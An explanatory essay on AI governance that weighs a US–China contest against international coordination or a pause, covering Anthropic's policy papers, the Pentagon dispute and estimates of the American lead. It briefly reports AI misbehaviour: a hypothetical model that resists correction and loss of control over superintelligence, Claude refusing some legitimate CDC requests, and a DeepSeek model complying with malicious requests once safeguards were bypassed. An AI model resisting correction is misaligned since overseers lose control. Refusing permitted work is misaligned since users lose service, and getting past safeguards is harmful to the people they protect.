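# AI as a contest with authoritarian states, and the case for international coordination or a pause

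## What are the two ways of framing AI governance, and what positions lie between them?

AI governance is the set of laws, company rules and international agreements through which people try to steer the development of artificial intelligence. Two competing views of its first task shape American policy. Supporters of the contest framing think AI policy should first ensure that democracies, not authoritarian states, lead in AI. The state they have in mind is nearly always China, the only country besides the United States with companies near the front of the field. Supporters of the coordination framing think AI policy should first secure joint limits among rivals, because the gravest risks threaten all of them.

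The debate is about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the strongest models, followed by Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. A country's lead is how far its best models are ahead of another country's, usually measured in months. Much of that lead depends on compute, the chips and processing power needed to train and run models. American firms design the most advanced chips and factories in Taiwan make most of them, so both camps try to influence AI development by controlling compute. Since October 2022 the US government has used export controls, legal limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment abroad, to slow China's AI development. Some supporters of joint limits would cap the compute that anyone, in any country, may use to train a model.

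### Who should hold it, and can anyone build it safely?

People who hold the contest framing begin by asking who should have powerful AI. They expect it to strengthen armies and police forces, and some expect it to give its holder a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. If they are right, it matters a great deal whether the holder answers to voters.

People who hold the coordination framing first ask whether anyone can yet build such AI safely. Their central fear is loss of control, when people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. They fear this most from superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. Recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones in a repeating cycle, could be one fast route to it. If each generation speeds up work on the next, capabilities may outgrow the methods for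 checking them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that this cycle was starting across the industry.

The basic argument for limits is that safety work takes time. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote for himself, made this case in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). He argued that each stage of development requires such work, and that developers fail if they lack the time to make the next stage safe. Handing the safety research to AI models would shorten the work, but it would still take time. Anyone who opposes restraint must therefore either deny that a disaster of this kind is realistic or accept that, where survival requires slowing down, "our plan is to die". The logic is hard to fault, but it leaves open how likely such situations are and whether a slowdown would hold in practice, which Carlsmith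 regards as the hard part.

Answering one of the two questions does not settle the other. A person can believe that a Chinese lead would be a catastrophe and also that American companies do not know how to control what they are building. An American victory would not solve the safety problem, and even if every state kept a treaty to pause development, they would still have to settle who holds power when it resumes.

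But the answers affect each other. If the first superintelligence escaped its makers' control, their nationality would make little difference, so who wins the race matters less as the chance of losing control grows. Someone who puts that chance at one in two has about half as much reason to care who comes first as someone who puts it at one in twenty. In *The Race to What?*, Stefan Bauschard (2026) made a version of this argument against Amodei. He asked why we should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes strong enough to outweigh manufacturing, alliances and every other source of national power. Bauschard accepts that the country cannot simply stop while China continues, but he objects to treating control as given when discussing China and as doubtful when discussing safety.

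### Pause, pacing and treaty

A pause is a halt to the development of more capable AI models, for a set time or until certain conditions are met. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without halting it. In Amodei's version, companies keep training models but take enough time to align them (make them behave as intended) and safeguard them against misuse, and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. A treaty is a binding agreement between states, which could use it to impose a pause, a limit on the speed of development, or a ban. A company can pace itself alone and a country can pause alone, but a treaty among states that distrust one another needs verification, a way for each party to check that the others are keeping the agreement.

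Halting AI development is easier to arrange than restarting it. Carlsmith calls a plain halt "red-lighting" and the approval of further steps, once safety work has caught up, "green-lighting". Green-lighting across borders would require an international body to judge whether a new model is safe. He thinks such a body would be difficult, though perhaps not impossible, to run without member states sharing algorithms and other secrets, which are much of what rival states are competing over.

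A person can also want the means to slow AI development without wanting to slow it yet, an aim Carlsmith calls "building the brakes". In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). The signatories included senior executives, and they wanted the tools for use if a slowdown ever became necessary, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). Signing the statement therefore shows support for having the means to slow down, but is poor evidence that the signatory wants a pause.

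### The positions, from winning outright to prohibition

The main positions can be ordered by how much each depends on China's consent. The position at one end does not depend on it at all.

President Trump wants to win outright. On 13 September 2026 a reporter asked him whether the industry should slow down or accept regulation. He replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", as Superville and Tang reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He allowed for some guardrails and suggested that winning would help with the risks. His administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is titled *Winning the Race*.

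Another position is to build a lead and then negotiate from it. Anthropic took this position in *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026. The company called for tighter export controls and for action against distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It wrote that together these measures might let the United States and its allies lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, and it described such a lead as a prerequisite for favourable terms with authoritarian states.

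Amodei's essay of September 2026 went a step further than the May paper and proposed slowing down within the lead. Companies in democracies would use some of their lead to work on safety, while the government kept the export controls and sought what coordination it could with China. He still rejected a pause, which he called infeasible and undesirable in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. His proposal changes the use of the lead from leverage in negotiations to time for safety work. If China catches up during that time, the democracies have less of a lead to bargain with.

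The AI Futures Project, which writes detailed scenarios of AI development, wants the United States and China to agree to mutual limits. In its scenario *AI 2040*, offered as a recommendation and not a forecast, decisive action by the two governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group wants a deal among all major powers and a "verified slowdown" by the two leading ones, with companies in several countries continuing to scale up slowly under the deal.

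Those who would prohibit superintelligence are at the far end. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that has long warned of human extinction from AI, drafted an agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, but let people keep using today's safe applications. The ban would last until development could proceed without the risks, so it is strictly a pause with a demanding condition for ending it. Under the AI Futures Project's plan, by contrast, development continues throughout.

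Some researchers reject the premise, shared by all these positions, that China is racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or outperforms people at most cognitive tasks. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argued in The Wire China in 2025 that China's leaders were pursuing economic growth through the wide use of AI, while American companies were racing each other to AGI. If Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke are right, the United States has no Chinese rival to beat in that race, and a deal with China may require giving up less than either camp supposes. Their evidence was about the Chinese government's priorities in 2025, and those priorities can change.

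### Where the framings came from

Ideas about a race to advanced AI are older than the present rivalry with China. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, wrote early about decisive strategic advantage. According to *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a Cairo Review essay critical of American chip policy, he was concerned with whether open or closed development would produce such an advantage, and was not writing about great-power competition. In 2017 Amodei, then at OpenAI, warned that a race between the United States and China "can create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen". A year later Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin, Jack Clark and others published a report on malicious uses of AI that drew attention to compute as a key factor. Clark and Amodei later helped found Anthropic.

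According to the same essay, the contest framing grew out of a shift in 2021 and 2022, when people who had wanted to keep dangerous AI from anyone who might misuse it began to focus on China. The essay is critical of this framing, and national-security policymakers came to it separately. In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created and former Google chief Eric Schmidt chaired, delivered its final report. The commissioners warned that China could overtake the United States in AI, and urged the United States to stay at least two generations ahead in advanced chips. Their report was a founding document of the contest framing, but it also proposed a joint limit, recommending that Washington seek commitments from Russia and China that only human beings may authorise the use of nuclear weapons.

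The coordination framing reached a wide public in March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors, and it called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Elon Musk were among the signatories. The laboratories did not pause. Amodei later wrote that slowing down had made little sense at the time, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. By September 2026 he thought the situation was "totally different".

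In November 2024 a second congressional body, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI before China, as GovAI's *Export Controls and Export Promotion* recounts. The Manhattan Project was the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Stargate, a project to put $500 billion of private capital into American AI infrastructure, followed two months later, as did an executive order that made "global AI dominance" national policy. The commission's recommendation came 20 months after the letter and addressed a different problem. The letter's signatories wanted everyone to stop until the systems were safe, whereas the commissioners wanted the United States to build AGI first.

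### Why the same people often hold both

Most people who worry about a Chinese lead in AI also worry about safety, and many who want limits would not want to cede AI development to China. Anthropic combined the two concerns in its paper, arguing that democracies must lead and that the United States and China share an interest in identifying and reducing the risks of frontier AI.

One of Anthropic's arguments was that when rivals are closely matched, developers release models sooner and take fewer precautions, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. This is a standard argument for coordination, but Anthropic used it to support a larger American lead. A lead over China can relieve this competitive pressure only if the pressure comes from China. If Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke are right that American companies are mainly racing one another, a 24-month lead over DeepSeek does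 little to relieve the pressure on a company whose closest competitor is in San Francisco.

Anthropic also argued that Chinese laboratories are less careful. If so, who leads would directly affect safety. By its count, only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. It also cited a test by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for American reference models. But the test measured resistance to misuse by people. It gives little information about which country's developers could keep control of a superintelligence, because no one has yet had to do that.

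The remaining link is bargaining power. Anthropic held that safety talks have the best prospects when the United States has a large advantage. The reverse is also plausible, because a China that is far behind might see any limit as a way to keep it there. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a reply to the paper in the ChinAI newsletter, likened the company's views to religious dogma and accused it of ignoring contrary evidence. Anthropic also competes with the Chinese companies whose access to chips it wants to restrict. That interest does not refute its argument, but it is a reason to ask for evidence on each link separately.

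Carlsmith also combines the two framings, but he starts from the need for restraint. He then lists ways restraint could do more harm than good, including by concentrating power and "ceding competitive ground to authoritarian regimes unwisely". He treats China's position as a constraint on how to slow down, whereas Anthropic in May 2026 counted safety among the reasons to get ahead.

Such mixed views are workable as long as the lead gives enough time for the safety work. Suppose an American company is six months ahead and finds that its newest model resists correction. If the repair takes four months, people in both camps can agree to wait. If it takes a year and there is no agreement with China, they have to choose between losing the lead and going ahead with a model that resists correction.

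## Why would it matter whether a democracy or an authoritarian state leads in AI?

The contest framing depends on the claim that the kind of state that leads in AI will affect what the technology does to people everywhere. Anthropic argued for this in its May 2026 paper, *2028*, and Amodei took the argument further a month later in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Their case has four premises, and a reader can accept some without the others. Powerful AI would free rulers from needing other people to enforce their orders. A lead in AI would turn into military power. The leading country would set the norms for how everyone uses the technology. A close race would leave developers with less time and less reason to be careful.

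### The two 2028 scenarios

Anthropic's paper describes two scenarios for 2028, by which time the company expects AI to match "a country of geniuses in a data center". They differ in what the US government does before then. In the first, it has cracked down on chip smuggling, on Chinese companies' use of restricted chips in foreign data centres and on distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones. Most of the world economy runs on American AI, and Chinese firms compete for customers only in a narrow group of autocracies. The United States has gained leverage over China on AI governance and trade.

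In the second scenario, Washington has left those gaps open, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China deploys its slightly weaker models faster across its economy and armed forces, so it does not have to overtake anyone. Its hackers have got further into critical systems in the United States and most other countries. Data centres built by the Chinese companies Huawei and Alibaba offer cheap, adequate models across poorer markets, which gives Beijing influence there.

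Anthropic presents the two scenarios as hypothetical illustrations of a policy choice, and they differ mainly in who has access to American chips and models. Neither scenario includes a developer losing control of a model, an American government using AI against its own citizens, or the two governments agreeing on joint limits. Anyone who thinks one of those outcomes is likely would need to compare a wider range of scenarios to decide how much an American lead is worth.

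### Repression without enforcers

Dictators need police, soldiers and informers, who may refuse orders or change sides. Anthropic wrote that this dependence has historically limited authoritarian rule, and that powerful AI may remove that limit. According to Amodei, a fully automated drone army could carry out unlawful orders that trained professionals would be more likely to refuse, and a surveillance system could infer the most private details of every citizen's life from widely available information. He thinks such repression could be permanent, unlike earlier tyrannies whose own enforcers eventually deserted them.

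The main evidence comes from Xinjiang, a region of western China where security agencies have used facial recognition, biometric data and communications surveillance against ethnic minorities. Anthropic also holds that Chinese exports of such technology have helped autocrats elsewhere stifle dissent. The journalist Alex Shultz attacked Amodei's views on China in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (2026), but pointed to ample reporting that the Chinese Communist Party uses AI to tighten censorship, and to reports that local police now have "predictive policing" tools.

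Xinjiang is good evidence that the Chinese state will use AI for repression when it can. It is weaker evidence that AI can replace the enforcers, because the technology there let officers do much more but officers still made the arrests. It also shows that a government can automate a good deal of repression without leading in AI. The tools in Xinjiang were not frontier models, and police need only systems that work well enough, even if another country has better ones.

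An American lead seems unlikely to reduce repression inside China. In Anthropic's favourable scenario, China still obtains the AI capabilities of 2028, a year or two late. If those capabilities are enough to automate a police state, the lead would only delay one. Anthropic expects the top AI systems in this scenario to reflect democratic values and make it harder for authoritarian states to infringe on rights, but it does not explain how American models would restrain a Chinese ministry that runs Chinese models.

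A chip shortage might limit surveillance in China more than a democratic lead in AI would, because monitoring the messages of a billion people takes a lot of compute. But a government that is short of chips can supply its security agencies before its start-ups. The argument that a democratic lead protects people is more convincing for those outside China. Such a lead could give other governments an alternative to Chinese surveillance exports and make it harder for Beijing to coerce them.

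### The regime and the people

Anthropic says it focuses on the Chinese Communist Party because no other regime is as able to use frontier AI to entrench authoritarian rule. It says it does not want to harm the interests of the Chinese people, and it praises China's AI researchers. The argument about enforcers depends on this distinction between the party and the people, because in that argument Chinese citizens are the first victims of automated repression.

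The distinction between the Chinese government and its citizens is hard to maintain in policy, because export controls restrict chips for hospitals and universities as well as for the security services. If AI brings the astonishing medical breakthroughs Anthropic expects, a delay of one or two years would also be a loss for Chinese patients, who never chose their government. The paper does not count that loss. It may be worth accepting, but an argument made partly on behalf of Chinese citizens should include it.

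Shultz also objected to the way Amodei talks about China. In a CBS interview in September 2026, Amodei said that "even the Chinese" did not want AI-assisted bioterrorism, and Shultz questioned his use of the word "even". Shultz also accused him of implying, without evidence, that people in China are unconcerned about losing control of AI. Anthropic's own paper contradicts any such implication, because it reports growing concern about safety among researchers in Chinese laboratories and policy circles. Amodei's June essay is more careful than the interview. It proposes a coalition of democracies that would eventually admit any country that met its standards, so membership would depend on how a government behaves, not on who its citizens are.

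### Does a better model make a country stronger?

Anthropic reported that the Chinese military already buys commercial AI, including DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyberattacks. It expects that a regime would field a new capability within weeks of gaining it. Amodei illustrated the stakes with a virtual country of 100 million geniuses, which could assign 10 million each to military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research and so on. He wrote that a country three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War.

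The purchases show that China's military wants AI, but not that it needs the best AI, since Anthropic itself estimates that Chinese models trail American ones. In May 2026, Anthropic put the American lead at "several months", far less than the three years in Amodei's comparison. A gap of months could matter as much only if progress became so fast that a few months made an enormous difference.

Bauschard asked what a country is supposed to lead in. A country whose model scores higher on benchmarks still has to find the minerals, build the factories and train the engineers to make drones, then move the equipment to where the fighting is. The United States could have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while China has AI running in more factories and vehicles. He would count an advantage as strategic only if it worked outside the laboratory, could spread at scale, and outlasted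 countermeasures and the next model release.

Anthropic accepts that faster adoption could outweigh weaker models, which is roughly what happens in its second scenario. It describes competition on four fronts: the intelligence of models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad, and political stability during the economic upheaval. It still puts intelligence first, arguing that better models drive adoption and speed up research on semiconductors, biotechnology and materials. That is plausible over several years, but this indirect route makes the link between models and military power slower and less certain than the image of swordsmen and marines suggests.

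The argument that it matters who leads is strongest for hacking, because the weapon is software and nobody has to build a factory. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks without human help. With its help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese state could have exploited those flaws before anyone fixed them. A lead of a few months is therefore valuable, provided that defenders use the time to fix flaws.

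A very large lead carries its own danger. According to a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, which Bauschard cited, Beijing might act against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort if it believed that American companies were close to AGI and wanted to act before their advantage became permanent. Anthropic instead expects an overwhelming American advantage to deter aggression. But deterrence works best on a government that can accept the existing balance of power, and a government that expects to be permanently outmatched has less to lose by acting early.

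### Who sets the norms, and who is more careful?

Anthropic holds that whichever political system produces the strongest AI will shape the rules for its use. In its second scenario, however, Beijing gains influence over other countries by selling them cheap systems that are good enough, without ever having the best model. If influence can be gained this way, norms depend at least as much on price and distribution as on who has the best model, and an American lab could stay a year ahead while much of the world ran on Chinese software.

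The safety case for an American lead rests mainly on Anthropic's comparison of Chinese and American practice, since American companies also race one another. None of the 13 leading Chinese laboratories in the comparison had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. In an independent assessment from April 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse requests in those areas far more often than American frontier models did. In the US government's test, an earlier model, DeepSeek's R1-0528, complied with 94% of malicious requests.

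Many Chinese laboratories also release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Users can remove the safeguards from such a model, and its developer cannot recall it. This makes weak safety testing more dangerous, because the developer cannot undo a mistake found after release.

These results suggest that the gap was real and persisted into the spring of 2026. But they cover only one model from each of two companies, and both companies have since moved on to newer models. Judging Chinese practice fairly at the end of 2026 would require the same tests on current models from both countries. Anthropic itself mentions that Chinese laboratories seem to be keeping their best models proprietary. This could help, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can block dangerous requests and repair weak safeguards. Anthropic suggests no safety motive for the change,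 however, and companies may not take these steps.

The American side of the comparison is also disputed. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that US companies were "carefully preventing" the risk that AI would not act as intended. Shultz called this untrue and pointed to OpenAI, which had just disclosed six more examples of concerning behaviour by its models. The disclosures show that American developers have not solved the problem, but a company that reports its failures can look worse than one that does not.

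### When a democracy is the one to fear

Anthropic's case for democratic leadership assumes that democracies would use AI with more restraint. Shultz countered that the United States, not China, was the only country currently relying on AI for military dominance. He cited the American war with Iran, and Amodei's statement in June 2026 that he had no idea whether Claude, Anthropic's model, had played a role in a strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren.

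Amodei accepts that democracies can abuse AI. In his June essay he proposed banning the use of fully autonomous weapons inside the United States and requiring courts and legislatures to oversee such weapons wherever the military uses them. He wanted people facing government action to have AI as capable as the government's. He also wanted to close a gap in American privacy law that lets agencies buy personal data from companies and analyse it in bulk. He wrote that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI, so both need checks on their power.

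His own company's dispute with the Pentagon was already testing those checks. According to the undisputed facts in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Those limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the military used the model.

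In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and on weapons that kill without human control. It argued that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him three days to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that might sabotage or subvert government systems, or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without limits. Lin later pointed out that the second threat treated the company as essential to national security.

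Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Formal designations under two laws followed in early March. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, the Pentagon official who had written the memorandum justifying it emailed Amodei about a revised contract and said he thought they were "very close".

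### Two courts, two answers

On 27 August 2026 Lin struck down one of the designations. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it due process. She wrote that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but could not impose sweeping penalties on a critic. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to deployed models and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. An appeal was likely, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

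The other designation rested on a 2018 supply-chain law that sends challenges directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. That court had already refused in April to suspend the designation, after weighing one company's financial losses against judicial interference in military procurement during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). At a hearing in May, two of the three judges questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026).

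Those two judges upheld the designation on 25 September, over the third judge's dissent. They considered it reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, raised the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude did refuse some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention before Anthropic resolved the problem. But the military used a different version, and the two disputed limits were contract terms, which could not make a model shut down.

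The judges also disagreed about what a supply-chain risk is. The majority held that the law requires no bad motive, so Anthropic's reasons for what it did were irrelevant. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought the law was aimed at deliberate, deceptive subversion. She objected that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk merely by being willing to enforce terms the Pentagon finds unreasonable. Both positions appear in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court.

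On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case. Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Pentagon had already moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic by September (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). In June, a presidential memorandum had also barred suppliers from disabling or modifying a model that soldiers depend on unless the government approves.

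### Whose control is democratic?

The government can claim to be defending democracy too. Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people, not "unelected tech executives", should decide the fate of the armed forces. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief on the government's side, made a milder version of the argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He wrote that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations. Nobody elected Amodei, and he says that AI companies need outside checks. Anthropic answered that it had never objected to particular military operations, and it repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

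The government's argument relies heavily on the word "lawful". If agencies can already buy data on Americans and have AI analyse it in bulk, they could build a far-reaching surveillance system without breaking the law. Citizens would lose much of their privacy even with elected officials in charge. Contract terms are a poor substitute for legislation on this, because they bind only one supplier and the government can go to another. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns.

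The dispute gives some support to framing AI as a contest with authoritarian states, but not enough to justify it. Anthropic publicly defied its government, sued it and won in one of two courts. Employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google filed briefs supporting it, as did 149 former judges. If Chinese laboratories are under the Communist Party's control, as Anthropic says, none of them could do the same. But Anthropic's resistance only kept Claude out of the disputed uses. The Pentagon remained free to pursue them with another company's model, so the public got neither limit.

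For people outside the United States, even a well-governed American lead would concentrate power in a small group. In Anthropic's favourable scenario, a few American laboratories lead the field. A voter in India cannot remove their executives or the US president. Constantin reported that when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two models in June 2026, Indian developers lost access overnight. Amodei's coalition would share chips and benefits among its members, but the country with the leading companies could still withhold more than any other member.

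Supporters of the contest framing can reply that democracies need not be trustworthy, only easier to correct than a one-party state with no independent courts or elections. That is reasonable, but it makes the value of an American lead depend on whether courts and elections can still correct the government as AI grows stronger. Amodei comes close to saying this in wanting the strongest states to be democracies or, failing that, to see "strong protections" against AI-enabled repression. By that standard, strengthening American legal limits on surveillance is part of the contest with China, and a lead won by weakening such protections would be worth less.

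### Can the leader use what it builds?

Anthropic's military argument, that a lead in AI could upset the balance of power, also assumes that the leading state can control its AI. Yet the company told the Pentagon that its own leading model, Claude, was not reliable enough to conduct lethal autonomous warfare safely. Amodei explained in an email that the limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes".

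The two statements are compatible. Later models may be more reliable, and AI can strengthen an army through research, hacking and planning while people keep control of the weapons. Amodei even sees a legitimate case for using fully autonomous weapons against foreign adversaries. But a state that deploys a model before it is reliable gains less from its lead than one would expect from the capability scores. Fear of a rival is one reason a state might deploy too early.

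Amodei wants outside experts to test powerful models for four dangers, including loss of control, and the government to have the power to block models that fail. That would give the final decision to the same government that blacklisted Anthropic for insisting on limits. His proposal calls for safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The Pentagon case suggests these safeguards would have to be strong enough to protect a company that the president has publicly attacked.

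## Is there a race, and how far ahead is the United States?

The case for a democratic lead assumes that the United States and China are in a race. A race ordinarily needs runners heading for the same place, a finish line, and a prize for whoever crosses it first. The American law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that AI has no finish line or lasting prize. Others doubt that China is heading for the same place. Nobody seriously disputes that the best American models are ahead, but estimates of the lead range from about two to ten months, depending on who measures it and how.

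### What is China trying to do?

The Chinese government's main AI policy, the "AI+" programme, promotes the use of AI in industry, science, consumer services and public administration. The State Council, China's cabinet, launched it in August 2025. Its headline targets are for smart devices and AI agents to pass 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The programme sets no date for AGI or superintelligence.

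Many Chinese companies have similar priorities. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin drew on 35 years of helping American firms build technology businesses in China. He described companies that use "good enough" AI at enormous scale, such as ByteDance, whose Doubao chatbot has more than 100 million daily users. He also noted that when the United States allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, the Chinese government required companies to get approval before buying any. A government would be unlikely to restrict chip purchases if it believed it was in a short, decisive race, but it might if it expected a long contest in which making its own chips mattered more.

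There is evidence on the other side, mostly from the companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said his goal is AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that his company's ultimate aim was superintelligence. Graylin stresses that Chinese laboratories compete fiercely with one another, but he accepts that the state can direct them when it sees a critical national interest. The government has already pushed some of them to adapt their models to Chinese chips before release.

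Spending gives a rough idea of how hard each side is trying. According to Brookings, a Washington think tank, Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in one year. Some Chinese companies seem to be pursuing the same goal as the American ones, but they have much less money, and their government's published targets are different.

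### Is there a prize for coming first?

The prize people have in mind is a decisive strategic advantage over all rivals. A lead in AI would become such an advantage only if it met three conditions. The leading model must give its owner a power that rivals cannot counter. The lead must last long enough for the owner to turn the model into that power. And unless the lead sustains itself, the owner must be willing to use it to stop rivals from catching up.

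The atomic bomb is the obvious test of whether a technological lead can be kept. Graylin notes that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years, from 1945 to the first Soviet test in 1949. The United States did not use that monopoly to stop the Soviet programme. Arbel and Tokson conclude that a country could win an AI arms race in a lasting sense only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research, or threatening annihilation credibly enough to force permanent submission. They argue that any officials who mean this by "winning" owe the public an open debate about it.

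Four years is also much longer than any current estimate of the American lead in AI. But unlike bombs, AI models may help design better versions of themselves. If this recursive self-improvement speeds up the leader's research, a lead of a few months could widen instead of closing. In December 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* placed this possibility at the center of the American debate over technology controls.

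Arbel and Tokson doubt that self-improvement would produce a durable lead. They argue that returns to research usually diminish and that progress would run into limits on hardware, industrial capacity and electricity. In their view, a rival would catch up soon after its own models began improving themselves. Parrack (2026), by contrast, thinks in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that if hardware limits self-improvement, it will limit China more than the United States. He puts the American advantage in compute at nine to one and argues that it will count for more as AI improves, because a country with more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments in parallel.

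Parrack also considers the objection that China might pool its compute while American companies could not. If five American companies split a ninefold advantage equally, each would have less than twice the compute of a single Chinese project.

Even a widening lead in AI won't let a state dominate others unless its armed forces can use the new models. Anthropic expects regimes to field new capabilities within weeks, but Graylin reports that approving a model for classified American military use can take more than 12 months. He cites reports that the military planned its operations in Iran with a version of Claude that was 20 months old. A three-month lead is of little military use to a state that takes a year to approve a model. China's nuclear weapons are another obstacle. Many of them are not connected to networks, according to Arbel and Tokson, so even a radically better AI might not be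 able to disable them.

The commercial prize looks even smaller, because customers switch between models based on price and convenience, and the top-ranked companies change places almost monthly. Arbel and Tokson admit there are strong arguments on both sides about whether some company will eventually lock in its customers.

### How many months?

Most measurements of the lead compare open-weight models with closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's own service. Chinese companies make the best open-weight models and American companies make the best closed ones, so the gap between the two types stands in for the gap between the countries.

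The newest figure, from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), puts the best open-weight model about three months behind closed models. Raschka used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that scores old and new models on one scale. For each open-weight model, he counted how many days earlier a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points.

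This kind of lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. Moonshot had already been selling access to the model since 23 October, as Willison (2026) noted at the time in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, and using that date instead reduces the lag to 52 days. On a different Artificial Analysis index, Kimi scored 55 at launch, ahead of Fable 5.1 at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Raschka avoided that index because its tests change from version to version, which makes it better for comparing new releases than for tracking progress over time.

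In cybersecurity the lag is longer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in October 2026 that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the best closed models. It scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the best closed models scored 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, warned that some of these scores come from only a few tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute had earlier found a lag of four to seven months for two older open-weight models, down from the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

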